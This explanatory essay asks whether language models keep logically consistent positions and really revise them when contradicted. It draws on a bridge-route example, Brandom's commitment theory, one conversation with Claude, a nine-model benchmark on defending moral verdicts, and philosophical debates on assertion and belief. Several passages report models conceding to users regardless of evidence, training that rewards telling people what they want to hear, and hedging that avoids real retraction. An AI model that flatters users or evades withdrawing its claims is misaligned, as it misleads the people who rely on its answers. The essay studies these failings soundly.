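# Whether language models reason with logical consistency and revise their views when contradicted

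## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer systems that learn patterns from very large bodies of text and use them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models, answer questions, give reasons for their answers, and often respond to an objection by saying that they have reconsidered. Whether they really have is partly a philosophical question about what it takes to hold a position at all, and partly an empirical one that experimenters can study by checking what the models do next.

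Suppose a truck driver asks a language model whether Mill Bridge, a fictional bridge on her route, has a weight limit. The model answers that it does, because the bridge dates from 1931 and every county bridge built before 1950 has a weight limit. The driver objects that the county register gives the year as 1962. The model replies, "You're right, and thank you for checking the register. That changes the picture, and I've revised my assessment accordingly. Construction dates really do matter when planning a route for a heavy vehicle."

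Each sentence of that reply fits the one before it, and the whole reply fits the conversation. This is surface coherence, which means that the parts of a text fit together, whether or not anything persists in the model behind it. But the driver still doesn't know whether she can cross, or which of its earlier claims the model has dropped.

She would learn more from its later answers. If she asks whether the present bridge was there in 1955, it should now say no. If she asks again about the weight limit, it should withdraw its earlier yes and say it doesn't know, because the 1962 date removes the reason for expecting a limit, but newer bridges can have limits too. If she asks for a route, it should need another reason to send her around Mill Bridge. If she tells it that she read the wrong line of the register, it should return to its original answer. The same gracious reply would have been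 a fault if she had only written "are you sure?" without pointing to the register.

### How a model produces a reply

A model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples users see. This distinction matters for any test of consistency because each answer is only one sample. A model that puts 60% of its probability on "yes" and 40% on "no" will produce both if someone asks often enough, and two opposite replies do not show whether the model strongly favors one answer or gives both similar probabilities.

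A model's context is the sequence it receives as input. It contains the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the software has fetched, up to a maximum length. The driver's correction reaches the model only as text in the context, as does the model's own reply once it is complete. The statement "I've revised my assessment" therefore becomes part of the input to the next answer, and may help bring about the revision it declares by steering that answer toward the new date.

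A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a context into probabilities. Developers first set them by pre-training, in which the model learns to predict how existing text continues. That text comes from people who disagree with one another, and Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that there would be no reason to expect a model that captured it faithfully to be coherent.

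Post-training then adjusts the weights further. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs. Developers use the ratings to train a second model to predict what people will reward, then change the first model's weights so that its outputs earn more of that predicted reward. Hofweber and colleagues note that raters can reward truthfulness, along with helpfulness or elegance. A graceful concession might score well on several of these qualities, even when the user is wrong. Lin argues that because the same weights carry the model's knowledge and its manners, post-training does not add a removable filter to a neutral core.

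None of this settles whether a model can keep a position. Knowing that training rewarded good prediction is not enough to establish what the trained model does internally to predict well. Lin calls it a misconception to conclude from "it predicts the next token" that "it is only autocomplete."

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates this reasoning like any other text, and it stays in the context while the model writes the answer, so it can affect the answer. The extent to which it does is called faithfulness, which has to be tested separately. Because sampling is random, two runs on the same question can produce different reasoning and different answers.

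This is one reason *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes a model from an instance. The model is a set of weights, and an instance is those weights together with the text in a particular context. Two drivers who consult the same chatbot use the same weights, but neither conversation contains anything from the other. A correction in the chat doesn't change the weights either, so someone who opens a new conversation the next morning may well read that Mill Bridge dates from 1931.

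Commercial products can add a memory that carries information between conversations. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes a version, introduced in April 2025, that draws on all of a user's past conversations unless the user turns the feature off. The software stores this information outside the model's weights and inserts some of it into later contexts. Anyone who wants independent answers from separate conversations has to turn the memory off.

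The question "has the model changed its position?" can be about an instance or about the weights. An instance can change its position during a chat because the new evidence is in its context, but the weights stay the same, so it would be odd to fault a fresh instance for ignoring a register it was never shown. It is still fair to expect fresh instances to agree with each other. They have the same weights, and none of them has been given evidence about Mill Bridge, so if one gives 1931 and the next 1928, the difference doesn't come from anything they have read.

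### Entailment, consistency, contradiction, closure

The model's original answer rests on a short argument:

- Every county bridge from before 1950 has a weight limit.
- Mill Bridge is a county bridge from before 1950.
- Mill Bridge has a weight limit.

We will call these sentences the rule, the date and the limit. The rule and the date entail the limit, which means that if both are true, the limit must be true as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains that a valid argument can still have a false conclusion, because one of its premises may be false. The driver's register shows that the date is false, but the argument is still valid.

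A standard way to test an argument is to look for a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The bridge argument has none. If the rule covered only *most* of the old bridges, the argument would have one, because Mill Bridge could be an exception. The premises would then make the limit likely but not entail it, and a model that declined to affirm the limit outright would not be making a logical mistake.

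A set of statements is consistent if they can all be true together. The rule, the date and the limit are consistent. Replacing the limit with its denial, "Mill Bridge has no weight limit", makes the set inconsistent, although any two of its statements can both be true. The rule and the denial can both be true if the bridge is recent, and the date and the denial can both be true if the rule has exceptions. A test that compares a model's answers two at a time would therefore pass a model that affirmed all three.

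Two statements contradict each other when one denies exactly what the other affirms, so that one must be true and the other false. "Mill Bridge has a weight limit" and "Mill Bridge has no weight limit" are such a pair. "It dates from 1931" and "it dates from 1962" are what logicians call contraries, which cannot both be true but may both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contradiction gives the example of a dog, which cannot be both black and white but may be neither. The difference matters when somebody objects to a claim, because evidence against 1931 is not evidence for 1962. A model that moves from one year to the other needs a source for the second, which the driver supplied.

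Closure concerns what else a speaker must accept. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* defines a set as closed under a relation when its members stand in that relation only to other members. If the relation is entailment, a closed set contains everything its members entail. The rule and the date alone are consistent but not closed, because they entail the limit and the limit is missing.

To begin with, "accepting" a statement can mean that a model affirms it when asked, which we can observe. This leaves open whether the model believes anything.

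Nobody fully satisfies closure, or should try to. The philosopher Harman (1984) observed in *Logic and Reasoning* that a person who drew every consequence of every belief would fill a finite memory with trivia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* adds the example of an arithmetical theorem whose shortest proof has more steps than the visible universe has protons. Someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic is hardly at fault for not believing that theorem. It is reasonable to demand only that a speaker who affirms the rule and the date also affirm the limit when the question comes up, or else take back one of the premises.

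The demand for consistency also has exceptions. A careful writer believes each sentence in her book and also believes, on good evidence, that the book contains a mistake somewhere. Those beliefs cannot all be true, yet it seems wrong for her to give up any of them. Harman also thought it sometimes reasonable to live with a known inconsistency, and keep it isolated, when one sees no good way to fix it. Since people are sometimes reasonable in holding inconsistent beliefs, a model's lack of perfect consistency does not show that it holds no positions.

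### Four questions

These terms divide the driver's problem into four questions. Do the model's answers agree with one another? Does it follow the implications of what it has affirmed? When something contradicts it, does it make the right change? And does it actually adopt that change, or only describe one?

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a model might affirm the rule and the date, then answer that it cannot tell whether Mill Bridge has a limit. Its answers agree with each other, but it has missed an obvious implication. Another model might draw the right conclusion from whatever premises it is given but fail on agreement, dating the bridge to 1931 in one conversation and 1962 in the next.

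Closure and consistency are linked in one way. Suppose a model affirms the rule and the date but denies the limit. If it then follows the implication, it also affirms the limit, so an inconsistency spread across several statements becomes an explicit contradiction. *The Normative Status of Logic* uses this to prove that closure entails consistency, assuming that nobody can believe and disbelieve the same thing at once and that disbelieving a statement amounts to believing its negation. The first assumption is plausible for a person but much less secure for a system that samples its answers and runs as many separate instances, because one instance may write yes while another writes no.

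Making the right change is a further ability, because logic does not determine which change is right. Harman's central claim was that reasoning, unlike proof, is a procedure for changing one's view, and that it removes beliefs as well as adding them. Suppose the driver had found a county notice stating that Mill Bridge has no weight limit, instead of the register. Logic shows only that the rule, the date and the notice cannot all be right. The rule may have exceptions, the bridge may be newer than the model's answer assumed, or the notice may be out of date. Choosing well among these depends on the evidence for each and on what else would have to change. Harman thought one should change as little as possible while keeping the whole view intelligible.

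Each of these repairs restores consistency, so a test of consistency alone would score them equally. It would give the same score to a model that dismissed all contrary evidence. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish how beliefs fit together at a time from how they change over time. A good revision also doesn't show that the earlier answers agreed. One instance may handle the 1962 date correctly while other instances of the same model still date the bridge to various years in the 1930s.

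The last and least familiar of the four terms is ownership. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, separates talking about a revision from withdrawing a claim in one's own voice. The model might have answered the driver, "If the bridge does date from 1962, the case for a weight limit would be weaker, and one would want to reconsider." That answer is true and well reasoned, but it doesn't withdraw any claim. The model would be withdrawing its claims if it said, "It dates from 1962, so I was wrong about its age, and I no longer have a reason to think it has a weight limit."

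The second reply is better, but a model can give it and, two answers later, still send the truck on a detour because of the weight limit. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving later answers that all fit the new date without correcting the old claim. Owning a change requires both withdrawing the old claim and acting consistently with the withdrawal afterwards. This standard comes from ordinary assertion, where a speaker who cannot meet a challenge to a claim, or to one of its consequences, has to take the claim back. The philosopher Brandom (2018) describes making a claim as committing oneself, and on his account other people keep score of each speaker's commitments. It is not obvious how they could do that with an instance, which can be held to its words only as long as one conversation lasts.

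## Commitment as something others can hold a speaker to

A driver who checks the chatbot's later answers about Mill Bridge against its earlier ones is keeping score on it. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom explains asserting by imagining a game whose counters are sentences. A player asserts a sentence by playing its counter, and her score consists of the sentences she is prepared to assert. He argues that nobody could recognize this as a game of asserting unless playing one counter sometimes obliged the player to add others. Someone who plays "The swatch is red" ought to add "The swatch is colored". If she doesn't, she has broken a rule, even if the other players don't expel her.

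A commitment that a speaker takes on in this way is a consequential commitment. Muhammad, drawing on Brandom's *Making It Explicit*, contrasts it with an acknowledged commitment, which the speaker avows. When the chatbot dated Mill Bridge to 1931, it acknowledged a commitment to that date. It also took on a consequential commitment to the claim that the bridge stood there in 1955, although it had written nothing about 1955. What follows from a claim depends on what else the speaker accepts. In Brandom's example, which Muhammad repeats, "it's red" is a reason to think that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry is unripe.

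A parrot could say "The swatch is red" perfectly, but Brandom thinks we would deny that it had claimed anything, because it is unaware of what follows from the sentence. A chatbot does better than the parrot, at least on the surface, since it will answer correctly when asked whether the swatch is colored or whether it is green. *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom's short summary of his approach, describes being rational as being able "to tell in practice what is a reason for what", which chatbots can often do.

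The other half of the account is entitlement. Anyone who makes a claim also accepts that others may ask for reasons, and good reasons entitle the speaker to the claim. A speaker can be entitled to a false claim, as the chatbot would have been if it had taken the 1931 date from a county web page that is usually reliable. Brandom calls two claims incompatible when commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. If the chatbot accepts the register's date of 1962, it loses its entitlement to 1931 and to the weight limit it inferred from that date. It remains committed to both until it withdraws them, even though it is no longer entitled to either.

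The driver keeps this record from her own perspective. She can include only what the chatbot would acknowledge, or she can add what follows from its words given facts that she has and it lacks. The second kind of record will often contain commitments the speaker would not expect, whether the speaker is a chatbot or a person.

### Doubts about commitment

Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, doubts that Brandom has made the idea of commitment clear enough to rely on this heavily. Brandom compares commitment to obligation and entitlement to permission. Laurier objects that people are permitted to do whatever they are obliged to do, but often commit themselves to claims they are not entitled to. Committing to something also doesn't give a person a reason to do it. A man who has said he will kill his neighbor has committed himself to it but still has no reason to do it.

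Laurier's main objection concerns how Brandom links one commitment to another. On Brandom's account, nobody can be committed to the sky being red without also being committed to its not being blue. But having the first commitment without the second cannot be irrational if it is impossible, so there is no norm here for anyone to violate. It would be irrational, however, to acknowledge that the sky is red and refuse to acknowledge that it is not blue. Laurier therefore suggests that an account of inference should start from acknowledgements, which are things people do, rather than from the status of being committed.

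This fits the driver's situation fairly well. She can record the weight limit on the chatbot's score without asking it anything, but to learn something about the chatbot, she has to ask and see whether it acknowledges the limit.

Laurier also repairs the definition of incompatibility. Read literally, the definition would deprive a speaker with two conflicting commitments of her entitlement to both, however good the evidence for one of them. She could lose her right to a well-supported claim by accepting a baseless rumor that contradicts it. On Laurier's reading, a commitment removes the entitlement to its rival only if the speaker is entitled to that commitment. A bare "are you sure?" cannot remove an entitlement in this way, as a register can.

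### One conversation with Claude

In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He finds four commitments in its answer:

- Autonomy: adults should in general be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
- Benefits: AI companions can give "genuine comfort" and help isolated or socially anxious people.
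- Risks: they can also bring dependency, social withdrawal, exploitation of emotional attachment and loss of privacy.
- Verdict: a ban would be disproportionate, and governments should regulate instead, with measures such as age limits and data protection.

The answer supports its verdict with autonomy and the benefits, and treats the risks as manageable through regulation. Evidence against the benefits should therefore weaken the verdict.

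His first challenge changed only the vocabulary. He asked Claude to reconsider in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and the "commodification of intimacy". Claude replied that these concerns strengthened the case for regulation but did not fundamentally change its view of bans. It now said that dependency can damage people's ability to form real relationships, that companies may exploit loneliness for profit, and that selling intimacy turns vulnerability into revenue. It defended its view of bans by comparing companions with social media, gaming and dating apps, which governments regulate without banning.

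Muhammad grants that this somewhat resembles reasoning, because Claude used the new claims to argue for stricter rules. He objects that Claude left its autonomy claim unchanged, even though a choice that a company has manipulated for profit is hardly the kind of free choice Claude meant in its first answer. Claude also never explained why such exploitation calls for regulation rather than prohibition.

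The argument does have that gap, but it is less clear that Claude should have changed its verdict. The challenge contained no new evidence, and the first answer had already listed the exploitation of emotional attachment among the risks. Someone who had weighed that risk properly the first time could reasonably keep the same verdict after hearing it described in harsher words.

In the second challenge, Muhammad questioned the benefits. He told Claude to suppose that, according to long-term research, AI companions make people much more withdrawn and harm their mental health, and asked whether this conflicted with the claim about comfort. Claude agreed that such evidence "would create significant tension" with its earlier claims, "would directly contradict those benefits", and would weaken the premise that adults are making informed choices. It noted that governments do ban some dangerous drugs,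 unsafe medical devices and predatory financial products. It then made its verdict conditional, saying that bans may be justified if the harms are serious, widespread and impossible to mitigate, and that regulation is better otherwise.

Claude's position did move, but Muhammad finds no sentence in which Claude says that, given this evidence, its claim about genuine comfort was false. Claude wrote "if the data showed", and so never committed itself to the finding. It also asked whether the harms might be concentrated among vulnerable people, whether better design could reduce them and whether a ban would create a black market. Muhammad calls these sensible questions but thinks they mostly helped Claude avoid reversing itself. He concludes that Claude described how a rational agent would revise its view, but did not carry out the revision in its own voice.

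### Caution or evasion

Whether this was a failure depends partly on what Claude was entitled to say given the stipulated finding. Muhammad stipulated the studies and did not cite any. On Laurier's reading of incompatibility, an unsupported claim cannot remove a speaker's entitlement to a rival claim. A model that declared its earlier answer false because a user mentioned unnamed studies could be criticized for the opposite fault, giving up its positions to anyone who pushes back.

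Muhammad anticipates part of this when he says that caution itself is not the problem, and that Claude used it to describe a defeat without accepting the claim that would cause that defeat. He has a point. Someone who makes a stipulation invites the other person to reason within it, and a physics student told to ignore friction should not keep writing "if there were no friction". Claude could have written, "Granting those studies, I withdraw my claim that companions are good for people overall." That sentence is still conditional on the studies, but it withdraws the claim, whereas "This would warrant reconsidering my position" postpones the withdrawal.

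But the withdrawal Muhammad asks for would have gone too far. A companion can comfort a lonely man tonight and still leave him lonelier in a year. Some people can also gain even if the average effect is harmful, and Muhammad himself reads the first answer as claiming only that at least some users benefit overall. So the finding doesn't contradict the statement that companions *can* give genuine comfort. It would have been accurate to keep that statement and drop any suggestion that companions do good in general. If anything, Claude conceded too much when it agreed that the finding would directly contradict the benefits.

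*Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family* argues that Brandom's model cannot account for speech acts that resemble assertion but carry a weaker or different commitment. Guesses, suppositions and hedged statements would be natural examples. If the argument is right, someone who keeps score in Brandom's way may record a hypothetical answer as a failure to assert, when it was a legitimate speech act of another kind.

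A few more questions would have helped show whether Claude was being cautious or evasive. Muhammad could have asked, in the same conversation, whether a lonely friend should try an AI companion. If Claude had recommended one as warmly as before, then acknowledging a tension had not changed its advice. He could also have given Claude a real study to see whether it would clearly withdraw its claim, which it did not do when the study was hypothetical. The controlled retraction experiments discussed later use a similar approach.

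### Whether the bar is too high

Muhammad was looking for a retraction that binds the speaker from then on. He says Brandom's standard requires only that a conflict between claims *can* lead to such a retraction, not that speakers keep score perfectly. Requiring perfect scorekeeping of Claude may seem unfair, since people forget what they said, overlook conflicts and cover their reversals with talk of nuance. Muhammad concedes that his test is narrow and his standard strict, and that on looser standards Claude's answers would count as reasons, because they are coherent and often useful.

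A harder version of the objection is that people given the same three prompts would hedge just as Claude did. Muhammad replies that people share a practice that can repair such lapses. Others can remind a speaker of what she said, she can admit the conflict, and they can later hold her to the admission. He quotes Brandom's remark that no pattern of moves by a single individual could give that individual's states this kind of content. He thinks that in Claude's case the readers supply the continuity.

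These two replies are hard to reconcile. According to the first, Claude fell short because it did not write a certain kind of sentence, but according to the second, no sentence would have been enough because Claude has no place in a practice that can bind it. If the second reply is right, the three prompts could not have had any other result, so the transcript is not evidence for it. Besides, Muhammad did remind Claude of its earlier claim, and Claude admitted the tension. He could have kept holding it to that admission until the conversation ended.

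The case is weak evidence about language models in general. It is one conversation with one model, with one reply sampled per prompt, so the same prompts might produce a plain withdrawal another time. No human answered the prompts for comparison, and the exchange is more than a year old, which is a long time for this technology. It does show that a model can explain clearly what a revision would involve without finishing the revision. Larger studies are needed to measure how often this happens.

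### Nine models under questioning

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, questioned nine models about 200 moral dilemmas. They chose dilemmas with no clearly preferable action, so they could score only how well each model defended its verdict.

Each model first gave a verdict on a dilemma. The researchers separated the reasoning it wrote beforehand from the justification it gave the reader, and ran the remaining steps on both. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the type of argument each text relied on, such as an argument from consequences or from analogy. The types come from the philosopher Douglas Walton, who listed critical questions that could defeat each one. For an argument from analogy, one such question is whether the two cases differ in some way that matters. The judge rewrote these questions to fit the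 dilemma, and the model under test answered them.

Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored the defence on whether its claims were reasonable to believe, were relevant to the conclusion and gave enough reason for it. They also rated commitment stability, which is whether the defending model held a steady position from one answer to the next, but this rating did not count toward the quality score. In the table, a failure is the lowest possible mark on at least one quality criterion.

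| Model | Average quality (0–1) | Commitment stability (0–1) | Scored defences with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 11.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.91 | 3.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.91 | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.91 | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 12.8% |
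| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 50.6% |

All nine models stayed on the subject and gave recognizable answers to the objections. The failures came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, whose defences often gave too little reason for the conclusion. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words like "might" and "perhaps", about 13 per thousand words against 9. Models openly contradicted themselves or abandoned the original argument in only 2.1% of scored defences. Like Claude in Muhammad's conversation, the models tended to qualify their claims under questioning and seldom took them back.

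The stability column does not rank models by accountability. A model could score 0.91 by never conceding anything, yet narrowing a claim is often the right response when a good question exposes a weakness in an argument about a hard dilemma. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric cannot separate a warranted qualification from an evasive one. They searched the defences for explicit concessions such as "you're right" and found none in 96.7% of them, which did not settle whether the qualifications were warranted.

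Models defended the reasoning they wrote before the verdict slightly better than the justification they gave afterwards. The differences were at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and appeared on every criterion except the relevance of individual answers, where nearly all scores were close to the maximum. When defending its reasoning, a model received both the reasoning and the justification, and the researchers could not rule out that this extra text caused the difference. The type of argument differed between reasoning and justification in roughly a fifth to two fifths of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Both comparisons exclude GPT-5.4 because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning.

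The judging is another weakness. The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed. But only 18.2% of defences failed, and two judges failing defences at random at that rate would agree about 70% of the time. Both judges were also contestants, and GPT-5.4 came first. Claude's poor result probably isn't due only to judging itself harshly, since GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences on overall sufficiency about as often as Claude did. Llama's poor result may be partly due to a formatting problem, because it often ignored the answer format and the software then split its text in the wrong place. The researchers also set the reasoning effort to low, and neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 is now its maker's strongest model.

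A model can also defend a verdict well without keeping to it. Henselmans and colleagues report that in related work the same models failed tests of coherence when they had to make moral decisions as agents. The researchers would like future tests to include the people a decision affects, who could accept or reject a model's concessions. Such tests would be closer to Brandom's account, in which a speaker owes her reasons to somebody, though some philosophers doubt that a model can owe anybody anything.

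### Whether a model can assert anything

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that only the human in a conversation with a language model keeps score. Only people decide whether an output is correct and answer for what happens when someone acts on it, and the output has no standing until people take it up. He thinks this holds however capable the model becomes. On his account, to undertake a commitment is to hold a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you and you bear the consequences of losing your entitlement, and no behavior could prove that a system holds such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

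Fenoglio's last condition doesn't separate models from people as clearly as he suggests. On Brandom's account, a person's claims, too, get their standing from a practice in which others attribute commitments to her. Models may also keep score of a speaker's commitments. A chatbot can tell the driver that her planned route conflicts with what she said earlier about her truck's weight. Fenoglio would call this one more output for her to assess. His case then rests mainly on sanction and responsibility, meaning that someone who makes a false claim has something to lose.

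Butlin and Viebahn develop this idea in an argument that Williams and Bayne (2024) present and answer in *Chatting with Bots*. Butlin and Viebahn say that a speaker can make assertions only if it is open to sanction. Others must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for it. They think chatbots meet the first condition, and that some may meet the second because human ratings shape them in training. But they compare this to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a complaint button, which responds to criticism without anything bad happening to it. Losing credibility would probably be bad for a chatbot only if it were conscious or cared about something, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

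The difference between a model and an instance adds to the difficulty. If the driver gives the answer about Mill Bridge a bad rating, the rating may change the weights of a later version, but it will never affect the instance that made the claim. The nearest thing to a sanction falls on the company, which may lose a customer.

One could therefore treat the company as the speaker. Nickel, whose view Williams and Bayne also discuss, compares machine speech to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for the request. Treating an organization as the speaker works best when it has endorsed a system's outputs in advance, as when a police department lets software issue traffic fines. If the county ran the chatbot for truck drivers, its answer about Mill Bridge could reasonably count as the county's own. Williams and Bayne object that with a general-purpose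 chatbot, it is hard to find anyone to attribute the assertion to, since nobody decided to claim anything about the bridge. They also reject the view that users only pretend to converse, as children pretend that a cardboard box is a fire engine, because it puts chatbots on a level with pocket calculators and they think there is a real difference between the two.

Williams and Bayne start their own proposal with a toddler who, asked what she did today, says "zoo!" It is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, because she has only part of the understanding, intentions and grasp of norms that assertion seems to require. They call her a proto-asserter, and they apply the term to chatbots too. Many chatbot outputs have the function of informing people, and chatbots seem to distinguish between asserting, asking and telling stories. Williams and Bayne also say that advanced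 chatbots defend and explain their claims, avoid contradicting them, and retract them when shown to be wrong, all to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly. They give no measurements for this, and they accept that later evidence could overturn their classification. An advantage of treating assertion as a matter of degree is that tests of consistency and retraction can count for or against that classification. For Fenoglio, no result from such tests could settle whether chatbots make assertions.

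Cappelen and Dever (2021) predicted in *Making AI Intelligible* that existing theories of assertion would prove too closely tied to human speakers and that a more abstract notion would fit machines. They were writing before ChatGPT, and their main example was a credit-scoring program. They did not develop the more abstract notion, partly because one of them doubts that assertion is a useful category at all. Williams and Bayne reply, reasonably, that someone would have to develop the new theory and show that it is better than the old ones.

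Cappelen and Dever list a theory from the philosopher John MacFarlane, on which asserting something commits the speaker to withdrawing it if it turns out to be untrue. Experimenters can check whether a model reliably withdraws false claims. Fenoglio could still say that a model that does so doesn't therefore *owe* anyone a withdrawal. A driver choosing a route mostly needs that reliability. But if the truck goes through the bridge, she'll want someone who can be responsible for the answer, and for now that has to be a person or an organization.

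Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, use Brandom's theory to explain how the outputs of language models have meaning while staying neutral on whether the models have intentions. They argue that the theory suits this purpose because it puts the norms of language before mental content. But a sentence can have meaning by these norms even if the system that produced it isn't committed to anything, and Fenoglio could accept most of what they say about meaning. Their neutrality would also be hard to maintain if Laurier is right that acknowledgements have to play the role of commitments. He takes acknowledgements to be intentional acts, so to know whether a model had acknowledged anything, one would first have to know whether it can act intentionally, and probably whether it can believe what it says.

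## Whether norms of consistent belief apply to a language model

If a language model cannot believe anything, its two dates for Mill Bridge inconvenience the driver but do not make the model irrational. Hofweber and colleagues call something arational if no norms of rationality apply to it, as with a toaster, and irrational if it breaks norms that do apply to it, as a person does when she holds contradictory beliefs. They argue that whether these norms apply to a language model depends on how its developers trained it.

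### Why predicting text may not be enough

Hofweber and colleagues think it is too quick to argue that language models have beliefs because they know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something also believes it. People can learn from things that know nothing, they point out, so learning a fact from a model doesn't show that the model knows it. For example, a walker can learn from tracks in the snow that a deer went by, even though the snow doesn't know this.

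They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model has internal states that represent the world. Even so, they think a model with only pre-training behind it has no beliefs. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A belief is defective if it is false. Other representations need not be. Someone who imagines that she is the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake, but someone who falsely believes it has.
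2. Whether a model's internal state is defective depends on what training shapes such states to do.
3. Pre-training shapes them only to help predict the next token.
4. So a false state in a pre-trained model is not defective as long as it helps with prediction.
5. So no such state is a belief.

The conclusion holds even if the model has a detailed picture of the world. Suppose most web pages wrongly date Mill Bridge to 1931. A pre-trained model that predicts "1931" is then doing what it was trained to do.

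Post-training can change the third step. If raters reward truthful answers, training shapes internal states partly for their contribution to truth, so a false state fails at part of its purpose. Hofweber and colleagues mention that developers could also achieve this by connecting the model to the world through a camera, or by pre-training it on text selected because it is true, since text that merely happens to be true would not be enough.

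If a language model's beliefs should be true, they should also be consistent, because inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. But while people learn from a world that contains no contradictions, a pre-trained model learns to reproduce text that is itself inconsistent, so pre-training does not push it toward consistency.

One difficulty is that the argument may also apply to humans. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, and true beliefs usually, but not always, helped with that. By the same reasoning, a false state in a human brain would not be defective as long as it helped the person survive. Hofweber and colleagues would have to explain why truth becomes a standard of its own when it helps with survival but not when it helps with prediction. Until someone does, the line between pre-trained and post-trained models looks less sharp than they make it.

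Even where the norm applies, an inconsistent answer is hard to interpret. The model may have failed to be coherent, or it may have accurately reproduced incoherent text, which it was also pre-trained to do. Hofweber and colleagues therefore want experiments on models trained from scratch on partly artificial text with a known amount of inconsistency.

### Whether raters reward truth or approval

The argument depends heavily on the raters, who can reward only what they take to be true. Hofweber and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that human perception has a similar problem, since our senses show us how the world appears, but they don't pursue the point further.

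The comparison helps them less than it seems to, because training changes a model to suit its raters, whereas a landscape doesn't change to suit its viewers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes this kind of training as making models better at "telling users what they want to hear". If a rater cannot check when Mill Bridge was built, she will score a confident wrong date as highly as the right one. If she is sure of a mistaken date, she may score the model higher for agreeing with her than for correcting her.

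So the answer probably varies with the subject. When raters can check the facts, they mostly approve of true answers, so the reward favors truth, but when they can't, it favors whatever sounds right. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming tasks that software can mark, so the reward for those tasks doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, a model could therefore have beliefs about arithmetic but only something resembling beliefs about whether governments should ban AI companions. They don't draw this conclusion, but it seems hard to avoid.

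A model trained to win raters' approval might still have beliefs. To please a rater, it can help the model to represent both what is true and what the rater would like to hear. Its representation of what is true might count as a belief, even if its answers followed what the rater would like to hear. The answers would then be poor evidence of its beliefs, which is a problem for any method that infers beliefs from answers.

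### Reading a credence from token probabilities

Hofweber and colleagues propose such a method. A credence is a degree of belief, and a model's own probabilities are about tokens, not about whether a bridge has a weight limit. To connect the two, they ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and look at how much probability it gives to answers that assent, such as "yes" or "indeed", and to answers that dissent, such as "no". They call the link the Minimal Assent Connection:

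credence in p = P(assent) ÷ (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Suppose the model gives 60% of its probability to replies that agree that Mill Bridge has a weight limit, 15% to replies that disagree, and 25% to replies such as "I can't discuss that." Its credence is 0.60 ÷ 0.75, or 80%. Leaving out the evasive replies keeps evasion from being mistaken for doubt. Hofweber and colleagues also leave out phrases like "I am quite sure that", so they can check whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence.

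The formula doesn't guarantee consistent results. The credence that the bridge has a limit and the credence that it has none come from two different questions, and both could be 60%. To explain why that would be a fault, Hofweber and colleagues use a result that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. If a true statement has the value 1 and a false one the value 0, the distance of the credences from the truth can be measured by adding up their squared distances from these values. With 60% in each statement, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever is true. With 50% in each, it is 0.50, so the second pair is closer to the truth whether or not the bridge has a limit. Joyce showed that whenever credences break the laws of probability, there are other credences that are closer to the truth in every possible case. This gives anything that aims at truth a reason to obey those laws.

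The weak point is the assumption that a high probability of "yes" means a strong belief. A model that has learned to agree with people may give "yes" a higher probability when the driver asks "It does have a limit, doesn't it?" than when she asks neutrally. The formula would then give a higher credence, although only the phrasing changed. Hofweber and colleagues accept that they measure only revealed belief, and that the method fails for a model that can lie.

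### Belief as what predicts action

According to interpretationism, having beliefs and desires means behaving in ways that make sense in light of them, so the view avoids the question of what an internal state is for. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) traces it to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett wrote that anything whose behavior can be predicted well by attributing beliefs and desires to it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

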